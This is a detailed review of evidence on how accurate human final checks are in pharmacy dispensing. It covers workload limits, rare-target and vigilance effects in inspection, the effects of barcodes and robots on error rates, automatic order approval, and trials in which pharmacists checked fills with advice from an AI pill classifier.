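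Imaging systems have raised this limit. The system scans the slide and picks out small areas (22, for example) for the cytotechnologist to look at. If they all look normal, the cytotechnologist can sign the slide off as negative without looking at the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved up to 200 slides a day for one such system.

Elsheikh (2012), who chaired a task force on the subject for the American Society of Cytopathology, criticised the basis for that figure. Nobody in the manufacturer's trial had sustained the highest speeds for a full day. The cytotechnologist with the highest average, 230 slides, worked at the microscope for only 4.2 hours a day, and the researchers had projected the result to eight hours. At 200 slides a day, a cytotechnologist has 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide and entering data take 91 seconds, which leaves 53 seconds to examine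 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds per area. At 100 slides a day, the time per area is 8.9 seconds. Handling and data entry take the same time at any speed, so doubling the pace cuts the time for examining each slide by almost three-quarters.

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010), three cytotechnologists worked first at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and then about 15% faster. Over eight weeks, their average rose from 87 to 118 slides a day. Colleagues re-examined every slide. The share of slides that the three cytotechnologists called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Their individual counts give 8.6% instead of 8.3%, a smaller fall but still unlikely to be chance. The share of slides they examined in full also fell, from 25% to 20%.

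The second examination found that they had missed 3.8% of abnormal slides at the usual speed and 7.0% at the highest, though this difference could be due to chance. Both rates are too low, because a second examination finds only about 30% of missed abnormalities, according to earlier research that Elsheikh and colleagues cite. With that correction, they would be roughly 11% and 20%.

In interviews afterwards, the cytotechnologists said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They had set themselves a quota, although nobody had given them one, and two used a timer to keep up. Ignoring subtle signs resembles the change in Family's pharmacists, who became more reluctant to reject an item in their second set.

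A second study with the same design and another imaging system had similar results. As three cytotechnologists increased their pace from 77 to 114 slides a day, the share of slides they called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The two studies involved only six people, and the fastest phase always came last, so tiredness from the earlier weeks may have contributed to the declines. But unlike the pharmacy field studies, they measured the same people at different speeds.

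In 2011 the society recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per person. A slide officially counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if a full examination follows. If one slide in five needs a full examination, the limit of 70 allows 100 actual slides. Elsheikh (2015) adds that cytotechnologists should screen for no more than seven hours a day. Most laboratories were already below the legal limit. Birdsong (2012) cites a survey in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported fewer than 70 slides a day.

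A legal maximum can also become a target. In 2010 the FDA warned laboratories not to treat its limits as expected output, but some continued to set "expectations" for individual staff.

### Whether the evidence supports a limit for pharmacists

Gianutsos (2025), a review of American workload rules, describes a pharmacists' association's proposal more than 30 years ago for a limit of 15 prescriptions an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour day, and a 2017 proposal from Chicago's city council for 10 an hour. Shao and colleagues mention a legal maximum of 40 a day in Japan, and a Taiwanese standard of 40 a day for inpatients or 70 for outpatients. The limits differ so much partly because Taiwanese pharmacists fill the prescriptions themselves, while an American pharmacist may only check what technicians have filled.

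Gianutsos also cites several studies in which errors increased significantly above 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour. One of them is the 1995 test with 100 difficult prescriptions, which is too small to locate a threshold precisely. Malone and colleagues' estimate does not indicate a threshold either, because the risk rises steadily, by 3% per prescription, from the lowest workload to the highest. The Houston researchers said that further studies were needed to find a safe hourly maximum.

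A limit of 10 prescriptions per pharmacist per hour would have been expensive. The pharmacies in Malone's study filled an average of 1,375 prescriptions a week with 1.2 pharmacists on duty. If they were open for 80 hours a week, each pharmacist handled about 14 prescriptions an hour, so the average pharmacy would have needed roughly 40% more pharmacist hours to meet the limit. Based on the association Malone's study found, going from 14 to 10 would lower the odds of dispensing a harmful drug combination by about 11%. Having technicians take over pharmacists' other duties might lower the odds as much for less money.

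American states have mostly regulated working conditions instead. Illinois limits shifts to 12 hours and requires breaks. California forbids chain pharmacies to set quotas and lets the pharmacist on duty close the pharmacy if staffing is unsafe. Ohio requires pharmacies to answer requests for more staff in writing. Gianutsos reports that states have found such rules hard to enforce and that their effect on errors is still unknown.

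To justify a particular workload limit for the final check, researchers would have to measure the same pharmacists' accuracy at several speeds, using planted errors or a second examination of every item. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes a similar proposal for smears, in which laboratories would mix known abnormal slides into the routine work. In pharmacy, the simulation by Reilley and colleagues comes closest, but it compared only two speeds, enough to detect a decline in accuracy but not to find the speed at which it begins.

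## Rare errors and long sessions: laboratory studies of inspection

A final check can become weaker because the work before it gets better. If scanners or careful technicians prevent most mistakes, the checker seldom sees one and may come to expect that every item is correct. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Checking is also more monotonous when almost nothing is wrong, so detection may fall over a long session, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from laboratories, airports and breast-cancer screening, not from pharmacies.

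### Rare targets in visual search

Industrial researchers were studying the problem by 1968, when Harris published *Effect of Defect Rate on Inspection Accuracy*. The 1993 paper *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors find a smaller share of the defects at each reinspection.

Wolfe and colleagues showed a similar effect in 2005 with artificial baggage images. People missed targets four times as often when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, rarity alone raised miss rates from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. People in these searches can usually look for as long as they like, so the misses aren't caused by the picture disappearing.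 Some misses may be slips of the hand, since someone who has pressed "no target" dozens of times in a row may press it again too soon.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. If the same holds in a pharmacy, a checker who is good at catching everyday miscounts could still be poor at catching a mix-up that happens once a year.

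### How a checker with the same skill can miss more

Family used signal detection theory to compare pharmacists' first and second sets. The theory explains how the miss rate can rise even when the checkers' eyesight and knowledge have not got worse. It assumes that every item gives the checker some evidence that the item is wrong. Wrong items give more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, because a correct tablet can look odd in poor light and a wrong one can look right. The checker rejects any item whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

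In this model, sensitivity is the difference between the average evidence from wrong items and the average from correct ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages.

Suppose the checker's evidence that an item is wrong averages 0 for correct items and 2.5 for wrong ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.55, the checker catches 83% of the wrong items and rejects 6% of the correct ones, about the same as Family's pharmacists. The pharmacy then improves its filling, and the number of wrong items falls from 40 to 4 in 1,000. The odds that an item is correct rise from 24:1 to 249:1, a factor of 10.4. To minimize the combined harm from misses and false rejections, the checker should now raise the threshold by the natural logarithm of 10.4 divided by the sensitivity. That is 2.34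 / 2.5, or 0.94, which raises the threshold to about 2.5, where the checker catches only half of the wrong items.

| Wrong items per 1,000 | Threshold | Criterion | Detection rate | Errors missed | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.55 | 0.30 | 83% | 6.8 | 58 |
| 4, threshold unchanged | 1.55 | 0.30 | 83% | 0.7 | 60 |
| 4, threshold raised | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% | 2.0 | 6 |

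The checker in the last row has good reason to change the threshold, because the old one would require the pharmacy to re-examine 60 correct items to find three errors. Patients are also safer than before, because two errors escape instead of about seven. But escaped errors have fallen by a factor of only 3.4, even though filling has become ten times as accurate.

The 50% figure depends on the evidence varying equally for wrong and correct items. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite studies suggesting that it varies more for targets. With the ratio they give, the same fall in false rejections would leave the detection rate at about 65%.

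Experiments mostly support the idea that rarity changes the criterion. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of a study by Wolfe and Van Wert in which the share of images with a target rose and fell over 1,000 trials. The criterion changed with that share, but sensitivity did not. When 98% of the bags contained a target, people raised too many false alarms, the opposite of the mistake they make when targets are rare.

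Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.8 times the typical spread between participants (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift in the criterion is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The finding on sensitivity is also uncertain. If the evidence varies more for targets than for other items, the usual measure of sensitivity rises when people become more reluctant to reject, which could hide a real decline.

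### Radiologists at work

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who in these studies were radiologists and security officers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test under real working conditions. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a single session.

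The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

A shift in the criterion explains only part of this result. The laboratory figures imply a sensitivity of 1.79. With that sensitivity and 20% false positives, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, not 30%. Chance could explain much of the rest. Only one radiologist read each of the 50 cancers in the clinic, so the 30% has a confidence interval of about 17% to 43%. The settings also differed in more than the number of cancers, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no patients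 to manage. Evans and colleagues reply that people should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic.

### Detection over long sessions

Research on the vigilance decrement goes back to Mackworth's 1948 study of British radar operators, summarised in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015). The operators watched a hand move around a dial and had to report occasional irregular jumps. After 10 to 15 minutes they began to miss more jumps, and their performance kept falling until about the half-hour mark. Short breaks restored it.

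The jumps were so brief that a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. Speed and colleagues point out that the signals were also brief in the 42 vigilance studies covered by a 1995 meta-analysis, with none lasting longer than 1.5 seconds. A baggage screener can stop the belt and look again, and a pharmacist can pick up the bottle a second time. Results are mixed for inspection tasks that allow a second look. People who searched for weeds from the air got worse over several hours, while inspectors who tested metal parts at their own pace for four hours did not. Real inspectors also often look continuously for only 5 to 15 minutes before another part of the job interrupts them.

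The largest study found no decline in detection. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, report a randomised trial in British breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's X-rays. The researchers changed the order of the cases so that the two readers would be least alert when examining different women. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that this had no effect on the number of cancers found among 1.2 million women. Readers recalled 6.4 women per 1,000 for further tests at the start of a session and 4.6 per 1,000 after 40 cases, while finding cancers at the same rate. They apparently became better at telling cancers from harmless marks, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

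European rules let airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over 60 minutes in a simulation, with or without breaks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a later four-month study at an international airport, in which 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time and 19 kept to 20 minutes. Both groups caught about 86% of the test images. Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had many images per minute. Screeners in these sessions also got faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on.

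In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues cite, detection among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so misses rose from 6% to 13%. But these screeners had at most about 11 seconds per image, much less than the 35 seconds to a minute that an average American pharmacist has per prescription. In the four-month study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time spent screening, pace, date and hour of the day combined.

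### Artificial targets and other remedies

The 86% in the airport study comes from threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was artificial, and colleagues screen the bag again in case it also holds a real one. Airports use the results to monitor individual screeners, and in the United States, those who fall below a standard must take further training. Each screener in the four-month study saw an artificial threat in about 2% of images. Real threats are far rarer, but 2% is still low, since most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues classed as low-prevalence used rates of 2% to 5%. Screeners therefore probably still miss more than they would if threats were common.

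A second remedy is a short burst of frequent targets with feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and that only the bursts raised detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms. In a later experiment, newly trained airport screeners also found more banned objects during a burst, and they kept some of the improvement once the objects became rare again, according to Hopkin in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

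In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised the detection of targets in the original 250, whether the extra displays came in one burst or were scattered through the session. In a later version with two possible targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%. False alarms barely changed, perhaps because a T is easy to recognise once someone has looked at it. The contents of a suitcase are more ambiguous, so lowering the criterion for reporting a target produces more false alarms there.

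The benefit did not carry over to other kinds of target. When all the extra displays contained a T, students became no better at finding the other target, an O. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the extra targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them search more of the display. By analogy, planted miscounts might not help a pharmacist find wrong strengths.

Another obstacle is the number of extra targets needed. The scattered displays in Becker's first experiment raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. In a pharmacy where one item in 1,000 is wrong, somebody would have to plant about 110 errors per 1,000 real items to reach 10%, and about 20 to match the airport's 2%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

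Becker and colleagues list other experiments in which the prevalence effect persisted even when researchers delayed people's responses, split each display into two halves or showed people which parts they had not looked at. The effect did disappear when participants were told to pick the object that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. But this method flags an object in every bag, and when other researchers also asked whether that object was really a target, the effect returned.

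### What this implies for pharmacists

The case for a prevalence effect in pharmacists is mostly inference from these other tasks. Family's small pilot did vary the error rate but found no significant difference in detection, which was if anything better when errors were rarer.

Comparing pharmacy studies with different error rates does not show an effect either. Pharmacists caught 81% of errors in Lester's study, where about a quarter of the fills were wrong, 83% in Family's, where 10% were wrong, and 79% in Cina's hospital, where 3.6% were wrong. If they had adjusted their threshold as the cost-minimising checker does, detection would have fallen from 81% in Lester's study to about 50% in Cina's hospital. Pharmacists may adjust much less than that. But those in Cina's hospital had real patients, so a missed error was more serious and they had reason to reject fills on weaker evidence. Many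 of the errors they caught were miscounts, which may have been easy to spot. All three error rates are also far above one in 1,000.

Feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in the criterion when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, the effect disappeared in experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, and in one where people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. The face task is the most like a final check, because a pharmacist also compares an item with a reference instead of searching a cluttered picture. Pharmacists seldom learn whether an approval was right, which might protect them, but experienced staff know that errors are rare even without feedback. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues did not learn the outcome after each routine case either, and they still missed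 more cancers in the clinic.

The evidence on long sessions is closer to pharmacy work but still thin. Family's pharmacists got faster and rejected less in their second set, much as the airport screeners did over time. But Family's test lasted an hour at most, so it provides little evidence about the eighth hour of a shift.

Testing directly whether checkers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare would be slow. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%, researchers need about 80 errors in each condition. At one error in 1,000 items, the low-error condition alone requires 80,000 items, more than a year's work for an average American community pharmacy.

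## Barcodes and robots: error rates before and after automation

Barcode scanners and dispensing robots prevent many filling errors, including some that pharmacists used to miss at the final check. But a scanner only checks whether two codes match, so it misses the many mistakes that change neither code. Robots have also made a new kind of mistake possible, in which someone loads stock into the wrong place and the robot fills many patients' bottles with the wrong tablets.

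### What a scanner compares

When a technician scans a package, the software looks up the drug, strength and form for its barcode, compares them with the prescription in the computer, and raises an alarm if they differ. The comparison is no harder when two boxes look alike or when the last thousand scans all matched. A technician who scans every package is therefore very unlikely to send out 10 mg tablets instead of 5 mg.

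Vial-filling robots count loose tablets from cells that should each hold one drug in one strength. A carousel is a simpler machine that turns the right compartment towards the technician.

Barcodes and robots don't help if the prescription in the computer is wrong. Canadian Healthcare Network's *Missing medication, dosing errors and more* describes a pharmacy that sent its orders to a central-fill pharmacy, which fills prescriptions for other pharmacies. A patient's prescription changed from the antidepressant fluoxetine to another one, sertraline, but the central pharmacy learned of the change too late and filled the old order. The local pharmacy didn't know this and missed the error in its own checks. A scanner would have missed it too, because the drug matched the old order. In another case, the local pharmacy left the cholesterol drug simvastatin out of an order, so there was no package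 to scan, and the patient went without the drug for a month.

### Barcodes in an American hospital

*Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Poon, Cina and colleagues, 2006) measured errors in a 735-bed teaching hospital before and after it introduced barcodes. A research pharmacist inspected doses that had already passed a pharmacist's routine check, 115,164 in 2003 and 253,984 in 2004, so the study counts errors that the check missed. Its baseline probably overlaps with Cina's audit, which used the same methods.

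The researchers expected scanning to prevent wrong drugs, wrong strengths, wrong formulations and expired medicines. These target errors fell by 85%, from 0.37% to 0.06% of doses. All other errors, mainly wrong quantities and wrong or missing warning labels, stayed at 0.51%. Target errors that could have harmed a patient fell by 74%, from 0.17% to 0.04%. The 74% is probably the more useful figure, because the 85% also reflects the disappearance of expired medicines, which the researchers counted as harmless.

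The hospital used three set-ups, with very different results:

| Set-up | Stocking and picking | Doses scanned when filling | Change in target errors | Change in potentially harmful target errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day fill | By hand | Every dose | −96% | −97% |
| Carousel | Scan at stocking, machine-directed picking | One per batch | −93% | −86% |
| Alternate zone | By hand | One per batch | −60% | 2.4 times as many |

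The alternate zone held medicines that were too bulky for the carousel or needed refrigeration. All 13 potentially life-threatening target errors found after the change came from this zone and involved intravenous drugs such as the blood thinner heparin. Scanning one dose confirms only that dose, so if somebody has mixed two medicines on the shelf, the rest of the batch may be wrong. Technicians could also mix up medicines after scanning them if they handled several at once. When a barcode was hard to read, some technicians pasted its number into the software instead of scanning the package. The hospital later disabled pasting and limited technicians to one order per trip to the shelves.

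The increase in harmful errors is less certain than the reported *P* value of 0.014 suggests. The test treated each dose as independent, but doses from one batch tend to share errors, so a few bad batches could explain the increase. Some label errors also became more common. In the alternate zone, staff failed to attach warnings to concentrated potassium chloride, and in the two-day fill they often left off refrigeration labels.

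Pharmacists checked the medicines in both periods, so scanning must have removed errors that their check had missed. Where technicians scanned every dose, the target errors fell by 96%. A second person who independently caught 80% of the errors the pharmacist missed would have removed fewer, and in the oncology comparison described earlier, a second checker reduced recorded errors by just 29%. These figures come from different settings, but they suggest that, for the errors a code covers, comparing the code with a known right answer removes more errors than another human check.

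Poon and colleagues did not measure how many errors pharmacists caught after the change, so we can't tell from the results whether the check became weaker. Target errors would fall by 85% if technicians made 85% fewer of them and pharmacists still missed 20%, but also if technicians made 95% fewer and pharmacists missed 60%. The hospital had also reorganised its storage and picking, and both the staff and the observer knew about the study. Without a comparison hospital, the researchers could not separate these influences from the effect of scanning.

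### One wrong bottle, many patients

Staff still have to fill dispensing robots, and they can confuse look-alike drugs when they do. Pharmacy Times' *The Precision Prescription* (2026) nevertheless claims that the robots and barcodes "effectively eliminate" such confusion.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safeguarding the filling process using automated dispensing technology* (2024) describes a pharmacy that had rearranged its shelves, leaving similar bottles of the antidepressant paroxetine and the antihistamine promethazine side by side. Someone poured several bottles of paroxetine into the robot's promethazine cell. The pharmacy discovered the mistake about a month later and contacted every patient who might have received the wrong tablets.

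Most robots require only one scan per refill, even if the refill takes several bottles. A person adding 500 tablets from bottles of 100 can scan one bottle and pour in the other four unscanned. In another pharmacy, a bottle of the epilepsy drug topiramate went into a robot's cell for trazodone, an antidepressant. Pharmacy Times' *Ensure the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Technology* (2022) reports that the bottles were nearly identical and that both tablets were round, white and about the same size. A pharmacist making the final check noticed two kinds of tablet in one vial before any patient received them. The pharmacy now lets staff use only one bottle at a time to refill the robot.

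Each of those two bottles held 500 tablets. At 30 tablets per prescription, the wrong tablets would fill about 17 vials, or turn up in all 33 vials if the two drugs mixed thoroughly. A vial with both drugs may be easier to catch because the pharmacist can see the two kinds of tablet side by side, whereas a vial holding only the wrong drug has to be compared with a picture or memory.

Checkers have several chances to catch a repeated error. If the chance of catching each affected vial is *q*, an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* vials will leave before the first catch, or 0.25 vials if checkers catch 80% and four if they catch 20%. After the first catch, staff can empty the cell and trace the earlier vials, so one catch protects many patients. But the formula assumes that each check is independent. Pharmacists who can't tell two tablets apart will probably miss them every time, which may be why the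 paroxetine went unnoticed for a month.

### Later studies of robots and scanners

At the Kobe hospital, Takase and colleagues compared six months of picking by hand with two three-month periods after robots and scanners arrived. In the last period, pharmacists caught 50 errors in 114,111 medication orders (0.044%), compared with 0.204% before. Ward staff or patients later noticed 2 errors (0.002% of orders), down from 24 (0.015%). Pharmacists' median time per prescription fell from 60 to 23 seconds, mainly because support staff had taken over much of the picking.

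A second pharmacist still checked everything, but about 60 pharmacists caught only 50 errors in three months, fewer than one each. If pharmacists miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, they should do so here. The apparent detection rate was 96% (50 of 52 known errors), compared with 93% before. But two more errors that nobody noticed in the last period would reverse the comparison.

*Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (Yu et al., 2025) tracked a 2,202-bed Taiwanese hospital from 2017 to 2023 as it added three technologies. Reported dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% to 0.0038% of orders after the hospital installed automated medicine cabinets. The rate hardly changed (0.0035%) when it added barcode scanning for giving medicines to patients, as expected, since that system is meant to catch mistakes at the bedside. The rate then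 fell to 0.0014% with a smart dispensing counter, which lights up the right drawer and unlocks only that one.

The study covers about 127 million orders, but it relies on staff reports. Only four recorded errors reached a patient, or about one in 32 million orders. The observer in Poon's hospital found errors in 0.57% of doses even after the hospital introduced barcodes. The Taiwanese hospital may well have become safer, but staff may also have become less likely to report errors over the seven years, and the hospital may have changed in other ways.

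A Spanish study isolates the effect of a robot better, because the pharmacy already used barcodes when staff picked by hand. *Effectiveness of Pharmacy Automation Systems Versus Traditional Systems in Hospital Settings* (Shbaily, Dighriri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot reduced the error rate from 1.31% to 0.63%, or from about 43 errors in a sample of 3,284 to about 19 in a sample of 3,004.

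Shbaily and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and pooled nine of them, finding a moderate overall benefit from automation. But the Spanish study has 89% of the weight in that average, and the nine studies measured outcomes as different as dispensing errors, costs and chemical contamination. The review also describes one Saudi study inconsistently, reporting fewer errors with automation in one passage and more in another. A newer meta-analysis of 23 studies, *Impact of pharmacy automation on dispensing efficiency, medication safety, and user satisfaction* (2026), also found fewer dispensing-related errors with automation, again with large differences between studies. It found no significant change in dispensing time. Automation probably reduces errors in most hospitals, but these averages are a poor guide to how much it would help in a particular one.

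### What happened to the pharmacist's check

Some American states no longer require a pharmacist to look at every item that a machine has verified. Since December 2022, the Virginia Board of Pharmacy's *Regulations Governing the Practice of Pharmacy* have let hospitals skip the manual check of a drug that a technician takes from a carousel, if the technology verifies it. The Virginia Register of Regulations says that pilot programmes had shown carousels to be safe and that the change would give pharmacists more time for patients. In Texas, the pharmacy board voted in 2018 to let automated checking devices satisfy the requirement for final product verification, according to the National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS, 2018).

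Other rules still require a person to do part of the work. NACDS's *Pharmacy Technician Requirements Across the States* (2022) reports that in Arizona, a qualified technician may use technology to verify the product, but a pharmacist or intern must still check the label. This fits the results from Poon's hospital, where scanning did not prevent label errors. In Wisconsin's trial of technician checking, pharmacists similarly remained responsible for checking prescriptions with a technology override.

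States also differ on who checks the stock that goes into a machine. If an outside company fills a robot's cartridges, a Florida rule described in NACDS's *FL Rule Adoption APS in Community Pharmacies* requires a pharmacist to verify them and then a barcode, weight or similar check. Colorado lets technicians refill automated devices without a pharmacist's check if a barcode system or a second technician verifies the medicine. Relying on the barcode system is risky if it accepts one scan for several bottles.

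Neither Poon's study nor Takase's measured what happens without the final check, because pharmacists kept making it. But Takase's counts allow a rough comparison between errors that passed the check when people picked by hand and all known errors that reached the check once the robots were in use:

| Type of error | Picked by hand, after the check | Robots and scanners, before the check |
|---|---|---|
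| Wrong drug, strength or dosage form | 7 (0.004% of orders) | 1 (0.001%) |
| Wrong quantity | 12 (0.008%) | 32 (0.028%) |
| Other | 5 (0.003%) | 19 (0.017%) |
| All | 24 (0.015%) | 52 (0.046%) |

The machines alone chose the right product at least as reliably as people whose work was checked by a second person. For quantities and other errors, dropping the check would have let through more errors than were known to get through before. The numbers are small, and those in the left-hand column are probably too low because they include only errors noticed after the medicine had left the pharmacy. If more than about 50 others had gone unnoticed, the machines without a check would have let through fewer errors overall.

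Oregon's administrative rule *Robotic Distribution Systems* requires a pharmacist to visually verify a random sample of the electronic or barcode labelling at least every three months. Sampling suits persistent faults, such as a wrong barcode on a whole batch, but an error can affect many patients before anyone finds it. Suppose a pharmacist examines 5% of a robot's vials and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Each wrong vial then has a 4% chance of being caught, and on average 24 will leave before the pharmacist catches one. If a wrongly filled cell affects 33 vials, there is about a one-in-four chance that all of them get through. Sampling does little to stop isolated errors, since 96% of them would reach patients, but it can still show how common they are.

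### Automatic approval of medication orders

Hospitals have also automated some order verification, the review of whether a prescription suits the patient. With auto-verification, the computer approves orders that meet set criteria, and no pharmacist reviews them before the patient gets the medicine. This review is harder to automate than matching a package to an order, because the computer has no correct answer to compare the order with. It can check a dose against a limit, but a dose within the limit may still be wrong for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

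The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, does not accept blanket auto-verification of selected medicines. Its guidance, *Medication Dispensing*, requires a pharmacist to review all orders, with limited exceptions. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* gives the example of a critically ill patient who could be harmed by waiting for the review.

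In an emergency department, such exceptions can cover most orders. *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (Todd, Thompson and Russell, 2020) examined a children's department where doctors and nurses placed over 46,000 orders in a year. About 32,000 of them (roughly 70%) bypassed pharmacists through auto-verification. In a retrospective review, researchers can count the dose errors in those orders, but they can't tell how many a pharmacist would have caught.

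A medical laboratory found a weakness in automatic approval because it kept human review while testing the system. According to *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the software approved blood salt results that fell within set limits and had not changed too much since the patient's last test. Unstable voltage and changes in the water supply then shifted some results slightly. These results stayed within the limits, so the software kept approving them until staff noticed the problem during manual review. The laboratory then narrowed the limits to the normal range, which sends more results to a person.

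## Pharmacists checking with AI advice: the experiments

An image classifier, an AI system that identifies what a photograph shows, can examine the tablets in the vial and so catch errors that a barcode scanner misses. A University of Michigan research group has tested such a classifier as an adviser to pharmacists, who still made each decision. Pharmacists did not yet use such advice in practice when the group registered one of its trials in 2024, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*.

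### The Michigan task

In the trial by Lester and colleagues, 30 pharmacists worked on their own computers. For each item, they saw a reference image of the prescribed medicine, the prescription details and a photograph of the pills in a robot-filled vial, then clicked "accept" or "reject". Each pharmacist checked 100 items with AI advice and 100 without, in random order, and 24 of every 100 were wrong fills.

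The classifier estimates which National Drug Code the pills belong to. It analyses each photograph 50 times, randomly switching off some connections in its neural network each time, so the answers differ slightly. The code with the highest average probability becomes the prediction, and the spread of the 50 probabilities indicates how uncertain that prediction is. The screen shows whether the predicted product matches the prescribed one in imprint, colour, shape and score line. Four green ticks mean "accept", and anything else means "reject".

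Half of the pharmacists saw only this plain advice. The other half also saw a histogram of the 50 probabilities, which showed a single green peak when the classifier was confident and a spread of colours when it was not.

The classifier normally identifies 98.46% of images correctly. To make sure pharmacists saw enough AI errors in 100 checks, the researchers chose more of the images it had misread, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. Its advice was right 82 times in 100, because in three cases it misidentified the pills in a wrong fill but still correctly advised rejecting the fill.

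The table shows the share of items that pharmacists rejected. The rows for all wrong fills and all correct fills combine the published rates for each kind of advice.

| Item and advice | Items per 100 | No advice | Plain advice | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fill, AI rightly rejects | 22 | – | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong fill, AI wrongly approves | 2 | – | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All wrong fills | 24 | 81.2% | 90.6% | 95.0% |
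| Correct fill, AI rightly approves | 60 | – | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Correct fill, AI wrongly rejects | 16 | – | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| All correct fills | 76 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 7.6% |

Pharmacists with advice caught more wrong fills, and they did not simply follow the AI's recommendations. Someone who always followed them would have caught 92% of the wrong fills but rejected 21% of the correct ones. Pharmacists with plain advice caught almost as many wrong fills and rejected fewer than 5% of the correct ones.

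The size of the gain is uncertain because the checks without advice used different images. If those images included more look-alike pills, part of the improvement came from the difference in images rather than from the AI. Lester and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that every pharmacist saw the images in the same order.

### Following wrong advice and overruling right advice

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when checking for oneself would have shown it to be wrong. In a final check, the dangerous case is a wrong fill that the AI approves. Lester and colleagues conclude that plain advice made pharmacists more likely to accept such fills and that the uncertainty display protected against this.

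That conclusion rests on two images, each checked by 15 pharmacists per group, for a total of 30 decisions per group. Pharmacists got 23 of the 30 right with plain advice and 25 with the uncertainty display. At the accuracy rate of pharmacists without advice, they would have got about 24 right. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the displays runs from 14 percentage points in favour of plain advice to 27 points in favour of the uncertainty display. The classifier had misread both images, so they may have been hard for people too. Nobody checked them without advice, so the trial can't show whether the AI misled anyone.

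The evidence of automation bias is stronger for cases where the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill. Each group made 240 such decisions. Pharmacists with plain advice rejected 45 of these correct fills, and those with the uncertainty display rejected 33. At the rate without advice, each group would have rejected about 13. The images differed here as well, but this result is based on 16 images instead of two. Following the AI was also fairly reasonable in these cases, because 22 of its 38 rejections per block were right and rechecking a correct vial does far less harm than releasing a wrong one.

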